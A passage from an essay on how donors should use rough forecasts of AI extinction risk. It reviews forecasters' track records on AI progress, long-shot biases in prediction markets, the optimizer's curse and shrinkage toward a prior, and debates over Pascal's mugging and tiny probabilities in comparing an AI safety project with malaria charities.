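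The study also provides very little evidence about probabilities as low as one in a thousand. The researchers chose kinds of events that happen 5% to 25% of the time over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance of showing skill. The actual rates were 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told them to answer zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a zero for Sweden could have meant 4% or one in a billion.

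The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which has not happened since 1945. Nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. Because it didn't happen, the specialists scored better. If nuclear weapons had been used in combat before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73 (lower is better). As long as a catastrophe hasn't happened, whoever gave it the lowest probability has the best record, whether or not they were right about the risk. This will always be true of forecasts of human extinction from AI, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

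The specialists put the chance of nuclear use over 100 years at 40% and the generalists put it at 42%, so knowing which group forecasts better would barely change the estimate.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 included short-range questions partly to test whether accurate forecasters hold different views about extinction than less accurate ones. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

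On AI, both groups expected too little, the superforecasters especially. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
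| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures would imply a 1 in 500 chance. They aren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about the speed of progress than of four separate mistakes. Still, a forecaster who thought there was a reasonable chance of such a jump in speed would have given all four results higher probabilities.

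AI researchers and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in earlier forecasting contests, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt wrote that the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Forecasts from the Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best.

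The XPT's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so they were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a donor can't correct these forecasts by assuming that they always underestimate change.

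Across all 38 questions, superforecasters did about as well as experts answering in their own fields, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but there is only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and it did not beat extending the trend.

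The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of extinction and other long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore doesn't help decide between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and the experts' 3%. Skill may still matter to the long-range question, because 38 answers, many of them related, measure a person's skill poorly and could easily hide a modest link. More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

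### AI milestones in 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a larger exercise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. The questions cover the next few years, so the outcomes of some are already known.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed the forecasts a year later. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that the public and the superforecasters were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own forecasts, shown in the first two rows below, were both higher than most of the panel's.

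| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
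| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend then continued. Second, Todd misread how test scores rise. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so expecting the same number of points each year leads to forecasts of far too little growth from a low start. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports doing better since.

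Large misses were easiest on these questions. The forecasters did well on slower-moving ones. Most of them correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 people had solved only one. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous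 problem on the list. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 forecasters still put the chance of its happening that year at 5%. Even the September result seems to have changed few minds about the next problem, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

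Some of the other forecasts look worse than they were, because the questions required more than a proof. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerned a Millennium Prize Problem, and required the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030, but only 17 people had answered. A less demanding question on the same site, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters, which was a reasonable forecast for something that then happened.

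The expert panel's question allowed AI to work with people, but it was even stricter in one way, because it counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, at least two years after publication. The median expert gave 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. That forecast will almost certainly get an excellent score, although AI solved the problem in 2026. The one earlier award came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would make the right answer for 2030 "no" as well.

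Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that such a result might be a year and a half away. The 2% for 2027 reflected the prize rules rather than his view of what AI could do in mathematics. When a donor uses a low forecast about AI, it is worth checking whether its conditions explain the low number.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the XPT and on the expert panel, over five years and with different people. A few misses at 5% prove little on their own, but this pattern is hard to attribute to bad luck, even if the misses share a cause. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. He also reports that AI systems built for forecasting now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but have underestimated AI progress too.

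Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the danger from it. When Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's six premises, their median probability for the first, that people will be able to build very capable AI by 2070, was already 80%. Raising that to 100% would raise the product of the six by only a quarter, from 0.2% to 0.25%. Faster progress could also make the later premises more likely, since it leaves less time to make the systems safe, but we can't tell by how much from forecasters' record of predicting AI's results on mathematics tests.

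### AI forecasts that ran too high

Some well-known AI forecasts failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 public predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only one came true, the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.
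- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The 20% success rate partly reflects how the site picks and grades predictions. It deliberately picks the loudest ones, and bold claims with early dates fail more often than cautious ones. It also grades each claim as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd looks at how late the predictions were and judges the heads of AI companies less harshly. He estimates that things they expected in six months have usually taken six to 18. That is a much smaller error than the survey researchers' 2054, but still a large one for anyone who planned on six months.

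*AI 2027* described a scenario that many readers thought wildly fast, and its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

Forecasters seem to overestimate AI's effects in the world more often than its performance on tests. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because factories, regulators and habits delay the effects of new abilities. He expects self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert on the panel expects 7.3%. The outcome is not yet known, but it will be a fair test of his view.

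Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up well, while its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. The essay foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and it came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo thinks that extending trends on a graph worked for computing power and that politics has no equivalent method. A p(doom) depends both on what AI will be able to do, where some people have a good forecasting record, and on how governments and companies will respond, where almost nobody does.

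### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide far more data about low probabilities than tournaments do. Contracts on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents can be read as a 5% chance. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms (summarized in EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). Overall, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, but in some of the most consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Good calibration across a whole site therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on any one subject.

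Racetrack bettors have long paid too much for horses that are unlikely to win. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias, and Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, finds it in prediction markets too, mostly long before the outcome is known. Le used 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts to work out how to convert prices into accurate probabilities, mainly by raising the odds to a power, as forecasters do when they extremize a pooled estimate. A power of 1 means the prices were right, and a power above 1 means they were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average power rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead.

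Le's results vary widely by subject. The last column below applies the power for trades more than a month ahead to a 5-cent contract. It omits a smaller correction for markets where "yes" is generally too cheap or too expensive.

| Subject | Power | What a 5-cent price implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.6% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.6% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 1.7% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.36 | 1.8% |
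| Finance | 1.20 | 2.8% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 5.6% |

A 5% price on a distant political event may be about eight times too high, while the same price on a film award is roughly right. In weather markets, the bias reverses as the date approaches. Their power is 0.69 in the last hour, so long shots are underpriced.

The reason distant long shots cost too much is less clear. Traders may misjudge small probabilities, or enjoy a cheap bet with a large payout. Correcting the price can also earn too little to be worthwhile. Someone who is sure that a 5-cent contract is worthless can bet against it for 95 cents and collect $1 when it closes, but a profit of about 5% is unattractive if the money is tied up for more than a year without interest. Le measures the bias but doesn't try to separate these causes.

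This evidence doesn't cover probabilities as low as those in the argument about extinction. Le left out all prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, because a one-cent change matters too much there. Kalshi's lowest possible price is 1 cent, so traders can't use it to express a probability of 0.1%.

Le's correction comes from markets where unlikely events happened less often than the prices implied. Applied to the 5% risk in the worked funding estimate, its power for politics gives 0.6% and raises the cost per expected life saved from $250 to about $2,000, still below the $5,000 benchmark. On AI progress, however, events that forecasters called unlikely kept happening, so a correction based on that record would raise the 5%.

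## How ranking by rough estimates goes wrong

A donor choosing among several projects usually estimates the value of each and funds the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and warned that people who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average. Rougher estimates and longer lists of options make the effect worse.

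### The optimizer's curse

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the donor picks project K because it has the highest estimate, but project M is really the best.

1. K's estimate is at least as high as M's, or the donor would have picked M.
2. K's true value is no higher than M's, because M is the best.
3. K therefore falls short of its estimate by at least as much as M does.
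4. M's estimate is unbiased, so M's average shortfall is zero. K's average shortfall must be zero or more, and it is more than zero if there is any chance of picking the wrong project.

The effect can be large enough to account for the whole result of the worked funding estimate. Suppose ten projects all save lives at exactly the $5,000 benchmark. The donor's estimate of each has the same error as the worked funding estimate, in which two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 10. That gives a standard deviation of 0.86 orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates will be within a factor of 7 of the truth. The highest of ten such estimates is typically 1.5 standard deviations too high:

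*1.5 × 0.86 ≈ 1.3 orders of magnitude, and 10^1.3 ≈ 20*

The best-looking project will seem to save a life for about $250, the figure from the worked funding estimate. If a donor compared ten projects before finding that one, it may rank first only because its estimate was the most overoptimistic.

| Equally good projects compared | How much better the top one typically looks than it is |
|---|---|
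| 3 | 5 times |
| 10 | 20 times |
| 30 | 50 times |
| 100 | 130 times |

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but ten AI projects would probably share an estimate of the risk. If that 5% estimate is too high, all ten look too good, but their order doesn't change. Only errors in the other input, the share of the risk that each project removes, can then put the wrong project first. Selection then typically makes the winner look about 8 times too good, and the shared error makes all ten look better or worse relative to the malaria charity.

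The curse is also weaker when the projects really differ in value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with independent errors. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, which here means a factor of 7, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the donor picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a mistake in the simulation.

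### When the curse changes the decision

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic expected payoff, and that the decision itself may be fine. If the donor's estimates are all equally rough, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the donor should expect less from it than estimated.

Ranking leads to bad choices when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the top estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who funded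 the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who funded the project with the highest estimate overall.

This resembles a choice between malaria nets and AI safety, except that titotal gave both groups the same spread of true effects. The true effects of AI projects may vary more than those of health charities, with most projects achieving nothing and a few achieving an enormous amount. If the speculative projects' true effects were also four times as spread out, the right correction would be the same for both groups.

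One remedy is to make two independent estimates for each project. The donor uses one set to choose a project and the other to predict what it will achieve. The second estimate didn't affect the choice, so the selection doesn't bias it upward. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they choose a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. For AI projects, the two estimators would have to differ on more than details, because if both take a figure of 5% from the same survey, the second estimate will repeat any error in that figure.

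### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate. The result is an average of the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). This moves rough estimates further toward the prior than precise ones, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

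Estimates that are uncertain by factors of ten should be averaged as logarithms. If *m* is the logarithm of the prior's typical value, *s* is the prior's standard deviation, *x* is the logarithm of the estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error, then:

*corrected value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)*

In the worked funding estimate, the AI project looks 20 times as good as the malaria charity, so *x* is 1.3, and *e* is 0.86. Suppose the donor thinks a typical AI project is about as good as the charity. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so *m* is zero. If *s* is 0.5, the estimate gets 25% of the weight:

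*0.25 × 1.3 ≈ 0.33, and 10^0.33 ≈ 2*

The 20-fold advantage falls to about 2-fold. If *s* is 1, the estimate gets 57% of the weight and the advantage is between 5-fold and 6-fold.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Where 90% of projects fall, relative to the charity | Corrected advantage (median) | Chance the AI project is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | within a factor of 2.6 | 1.3 | 34% |
| 0.5 | within a factor of 6.7 | 2.1 | 22% |
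| 1 | within a factor of 44 | 5.6 | 13% |
| 2 | within a factor of 2,000 | 12.5 | 8% |

The AI project wins in every row only because the prior is centered on the project being as good as the charity. That assumption favors the AI project, since GiveWell searched widely for its top charities and a typical project of any kind is probably worse. If the donor instead thinks a typical AI project is a tenth as good as the malaria charity, the corrected estimate makes this one 0.4 times as good with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about twice as good with a standard deviation of 1.

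The medians also leave out the small chance that the project is extremely good, which matters to anyone who wants to maximize expected lives saved. The corrected *average* advantage is 3.5 if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 17 if it has a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of the second figure comes from the prior, so it gives little support to the original estimate. A bell curve that wide on a logarithmic scale implies that the average AI project is 14 times as good as the charity before anyone has made an estimate. A donor who finds that absurd should choose a narrower prior or a lower center.

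If the donor's prior is correct, the winning project will on average be as good as its corrected estimate, however many projects the donor compared. But *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that this fails if the prior differs from the actual spread of projects. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the overestimate in place.

### Where the prior comes from

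Someone who has made hundreds of similar decisions can compare past estimates with results to work out how much true values vary and how large the usual error is. Donors to AI safety have no such record. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst argues that this makes the correction unworkable for most causes effective altruists care about. The analyst calls the inputs "hazy probabilities" and illustrates how little supports them with a guess at the chance of seeing computer simulations of whole human brains within a lifetime. The guess starts at 1 in 10,000, changes to 1 in 100 on second thought, and settles at 1 in 1,000.

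The analyst is right that the prior would be another rough guess. In the table above, plausible choices of its width give answers from 1.3 to 12.5, and nobody has data that would show which width is right. But taking the 20-fold advantage at face value is also a guess, because it in effect uses an infinitely wide prior. That prior is harder to defend than any in the table, because under it a project a million times better than the best charities would be no surprise.

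GiveWell reduces doubtful inputs rather than applying a formal correction to its final estimates (*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, 2023). One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell considers this implausibly large, partly because the treatment had much smaller effects on schooling, so it counts only 13% of the effect. For seasonal malaria drugs, where several good trials agree, it uses the result almost unchanged. Its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost per life saved is plausible.

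Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programs by a low percentile of their estimated value, such as the 20th. For the worked funding estimate, that would give an advantage of about 3.8. GiveWell replied that it already adjusts its estimates downward, and that this further reduction would push them below what its staff believe. It also says it cannot tell whether its own method brings estimates closer to the truth, because it almost never learns the true values.

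Adjusting inputs seems the better method for AI projects too, if the donor does it before seeing which project ranks first. The obvious input to start with is the share of the risk that a $10 million project removes. A donor could look at what similar research groups or lobbying campaigns have achieved with that sum, and use this to set an upper limit on the estimate.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

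In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized these calculations more broadly. He objected to donors ranking charities by a formula without considering how well supported each figure is. By that method, someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should walk on if they guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

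Karnofsky compares the problem to choosing a restaurant. One with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect scores then gets about 4.0, and one with 200 scores averaging 4.75 gets 4.7. The site had no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky believes the rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

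Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charities, and it is the same weighted average. Karnofsky used it to criticize people who cut a suspicious estimate by a fixed amount, such as 90%, and call the result conservative. The right cut depends on how far the estimate is from the prior. With a prior centered on equality and a standard deviation of 0.5, a 20-fold advantage shrinks by a factor of 9. A 2,000-fold advantage with the same error shrinks by a factor of nearly 300, to about 7.

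He did not want donors to do this calculation for each charity, because he thought they could rarely choose a prior well enough. He preferred to rely on judgment and to look for conclusions that several unrelated arguments supported.

Toby Ord replied that this was an objection to calculating expected value badly, and that a donor should still choose the option with the highest expected value after adjusting for the prior. Amodei answered that the practical difficulty was more fundamental. He compared calculating the expected value of something like the rule of law to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He also warned that people tend to forget their doubts once they see numbers. Another commenter, Jonah S., worried about relying on intuition instead. If the best projects are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, donors who do so will probably miss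 the difference, because people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers.

A second commenter, David Barry, tried to quantify the dispute. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating one parasitic disease and assumed that this figure came from the top 5% of charities. He then calculated that a typical charity in the field would spend $4,500 per life saved if charities' cost-effectiveness varied over four orders of magnitude, and $260 if it varied over one. Barry later noted that he had left out the error in the $100 figure itself, but his calculation shows how two people could start from the same estimate and disagree by a factor of 17 about a typical charity's cost per life saved.

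### Sequence and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky favored cluster thinking over sequence thinking. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, puts a best guess into every step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several points of view, works out which choice each one supports, and limits the weight given to any uncertain one.

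His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help humanity settle space. The sequence thinker estimates the value of each and then applies discounts. The vaccine charity's estimate is halved for weak evidence and halved again for doubts about the organization, which divides it by 4. The space charity's estimate is cut by 95% for being speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons, which divides it by 8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's.

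The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favor of the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because it is a better organization, charities of its type have a better record, and it has more expert support. The cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times better, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing" the argument.

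Much of the case for sandboxing is that a long calculation can fail at a single point. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics with ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50% to 80%. If the right probability for just one was 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an unlikely requirement, the conclusion would be badly wrong. Karnofsky also notes that good forecasting systems combine several models. If one model's answer differs from the others by a factor of 10 billion, the most likely explanation is a programming error.

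A strict limit on uncertain arguments also blocks the correct ones. Karnofsky admits he first resisted several ideas because they looked like naive chains of logic, including the claim that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, and some views about global catastrophic risks. He later found that people had researched them more carefully than he had realized. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking overall, because it produces new ideas and lets other people find the mistakes. He advises using it to investigate a question and using cluster thinking to make the final choice.

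Cluster thinking seems sensible for choosing between AI projects, but it is hard to check. A donor who distrusts AI safety can always find enough "points of view" against it, and readers can't detect the bias by checking the arithmetic. Writing down the points of view and their weights before estimating anything would help.

### Vast stakes and Pascal's mugging

Correcting for the roughness of an estimate may not matter if the stakes are large enough. In 2013 Nick Bostrom used 10^16 (ten million billion) as a conservative estimate of the number of future people if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. His estimates that include minds running on computers are many orders of magnitude higher.

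The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody can estimate a charity's effect precisely enough to use such numbers. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses the objection, using a figure of 10^54 future people. With that figure, a donation that lowers the risk by one part in 10^17 is worth 10^37 lives, but one that lowers it by less than one part in 10^54 is worth less than one life. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell such probabilities apart. Alexander replied that people worried about AI mostly agree that the argument from such tiny probabilities is shaky, and that they don't depend on it or use it often.

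The same arithmetic leads to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

Karnofsky thought that shrinkage solved this. Suppose the value of a person's possible actions follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth *X*, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The weighted average is then:

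*X ÷ (X² + 1)*

There is less reason to pay the mugger as the promised amount grows, because after correction a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

Ord objected that the bell curve is the wrong shape for such cases, and the result does depend on the shape. On an ordinary scale, a bell curve makes an action worth 1,000 standard deviations practically impossible, so it rules out the mugger's claim before anyone examines it, and would have ruled out the eradication of smallpox too. On the logarithmic scale used for the worked funding estimate, a larger claim is still worth more after correction, unless its error also grows with its size. Shrinkage gives a donor a reason to distrust huge claims, but it doesn't guarantee that they will rank below smaller ones.

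### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the philosopher Bradley Monton defended doing in 2019. This matches how most people would treat the mugger, and it stops one speculative possibility from dominating every decision.

It is hard to decide where to put the cutoff. Suppose a donor ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000. The donor would then ignore the project in the worked funding estimate, which has a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But 2,000 such projects, each removing a different 0.01% of the risk, would together have a 1% chance of preventing one. The donor would reject them all if they were considered one at a time, but a government that considered them as a single program might fund them all.

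Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem is deeper than choosing a number. The argument works by small steps. Imagine that you are certain to save one life, and someone offers a swap that would save ten times as many people with 99% of the original chance. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 1,000 swaps, you have given up a certain rescue for a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving 10^1,000 people. Any theory of how to value such gambles must do one of three things:

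- It can be *reckless*, and recommend giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of a vast one.
- It can be *timid*, and at some point refuse a gain of any size because it slightly lowers the chance of success.
- It can deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is a form of timidity. It means that somewhere in the series of swaps, a 1% drop in the chance of success outweighs any number of lives. In *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Francis illustrates how unreasonable timidity can look in ordinary life with a person who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops.

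*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts recklessness, which philosophers also call fanaticism. Wilkinson's example is a donation that could either save one life for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Preferring the research seems absurd, but Wilkinson argues that every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse. For instance, anyone who avoids it must sometimes rank two options based on remote events that neither option can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

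These arguments show that every consistent position has a serious drawback, so calling fanaticism absurd isn't enough to dismiss it. It doesn't follow that anyone should pay the mugger, since someone may reasonably find timidity less bad than recklessness. A donor can leave the question open if their choice doesn't depend on it.

### Which AI arguments depend on tiny probabilities

AI arguments vary a great deal in whether the choice depends on a tiny probability. The probability of catastrophe is usually not tiny. Most survey medians are above 1%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is higher than the probability of many risks that people insure against. The probability that one particular action prevents the catastrophe can be much smaller.

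| Action | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A law that removes a tenth of a 10% risk | 1 in 100 |
| The $50 million political fund | 1 in 3,300 |
| The $10 million project in the worked funding estimate | 1 in 200,000 |
| A $1,000 share of that project | 1 in 2 billion |

The law is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because a government that accepted those two numbers would have ordinary reasons to pass it, even if its members cared only about people alive today. The $10 million project has a small chance of success, but so do many sensible precautions. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it is hard to find a rule that rejects mainstream projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even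 if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

The argument is less reliable when its conclusion depends on future generations. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the $10 million project matches the malaria charity at a 1 in 4 million chance of success. The required chance falls to 1 in 5 trillion if we count Bostrom's 10^16 future people. Nobody can tell a project with that chance of preventing a catastrophe from one with the same chance of causing it, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology.

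Whether the project is a Pascalian gamble can therefore depend on the donor's estimate of the risk. At a 5% risk, the project would save an expected 40,000 people now alive, which is a strong case even without counting future generations. At Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million, it would save an expected 0.16 of a life. A donor who accepted that estimate could still justify the project by counting 10^16 future people, which gives 200,000 expected lives at $50 each, but the case would then depend on a 1 in 50 billion chance of success.

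## When a rough estimate should decide

A rough estimate can settle a choice if only a very large error would change that choice. In the worked funding estimate, $10 million would save about 2,000 lives through malaria programs, at $5,000 a life, or an expected 40,000 lives through the AI project. The malaria programs would be the better choice only if the 40,000 were more than 20 times too high. If, as before, the risk and the share of it removed are each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, with independent errors, the chance of an overestimate that large is about 6.5%.

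This break-even test only requires knowing whether a quantity is above the level at which two options are equally good. People who disagree about a probability by a factor of ten may still agree that it is above that level. Robert Lempert, in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014), recommends using cost-benefit calculations this way to find out which disagreements change the ranking of the options.

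To match the malaria programs, the project needs at least a 1 in 4 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is the risk of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the project removes. The stated share is 1 in 10,000, and the table gives the smallest share that would be enough.

| Risk of AI killing everyone | Smallest share the project must remove |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 800,000 |
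| 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) | more than all of it |

A donor who accepts the superforecasters' figure should fund the project only if the stated share is no more than about 1.5 times the true share. If Thorstad's figure is right, even a project that removed the entire risk would save only 1,600 expected lives, fewer than the malaria programs would save.

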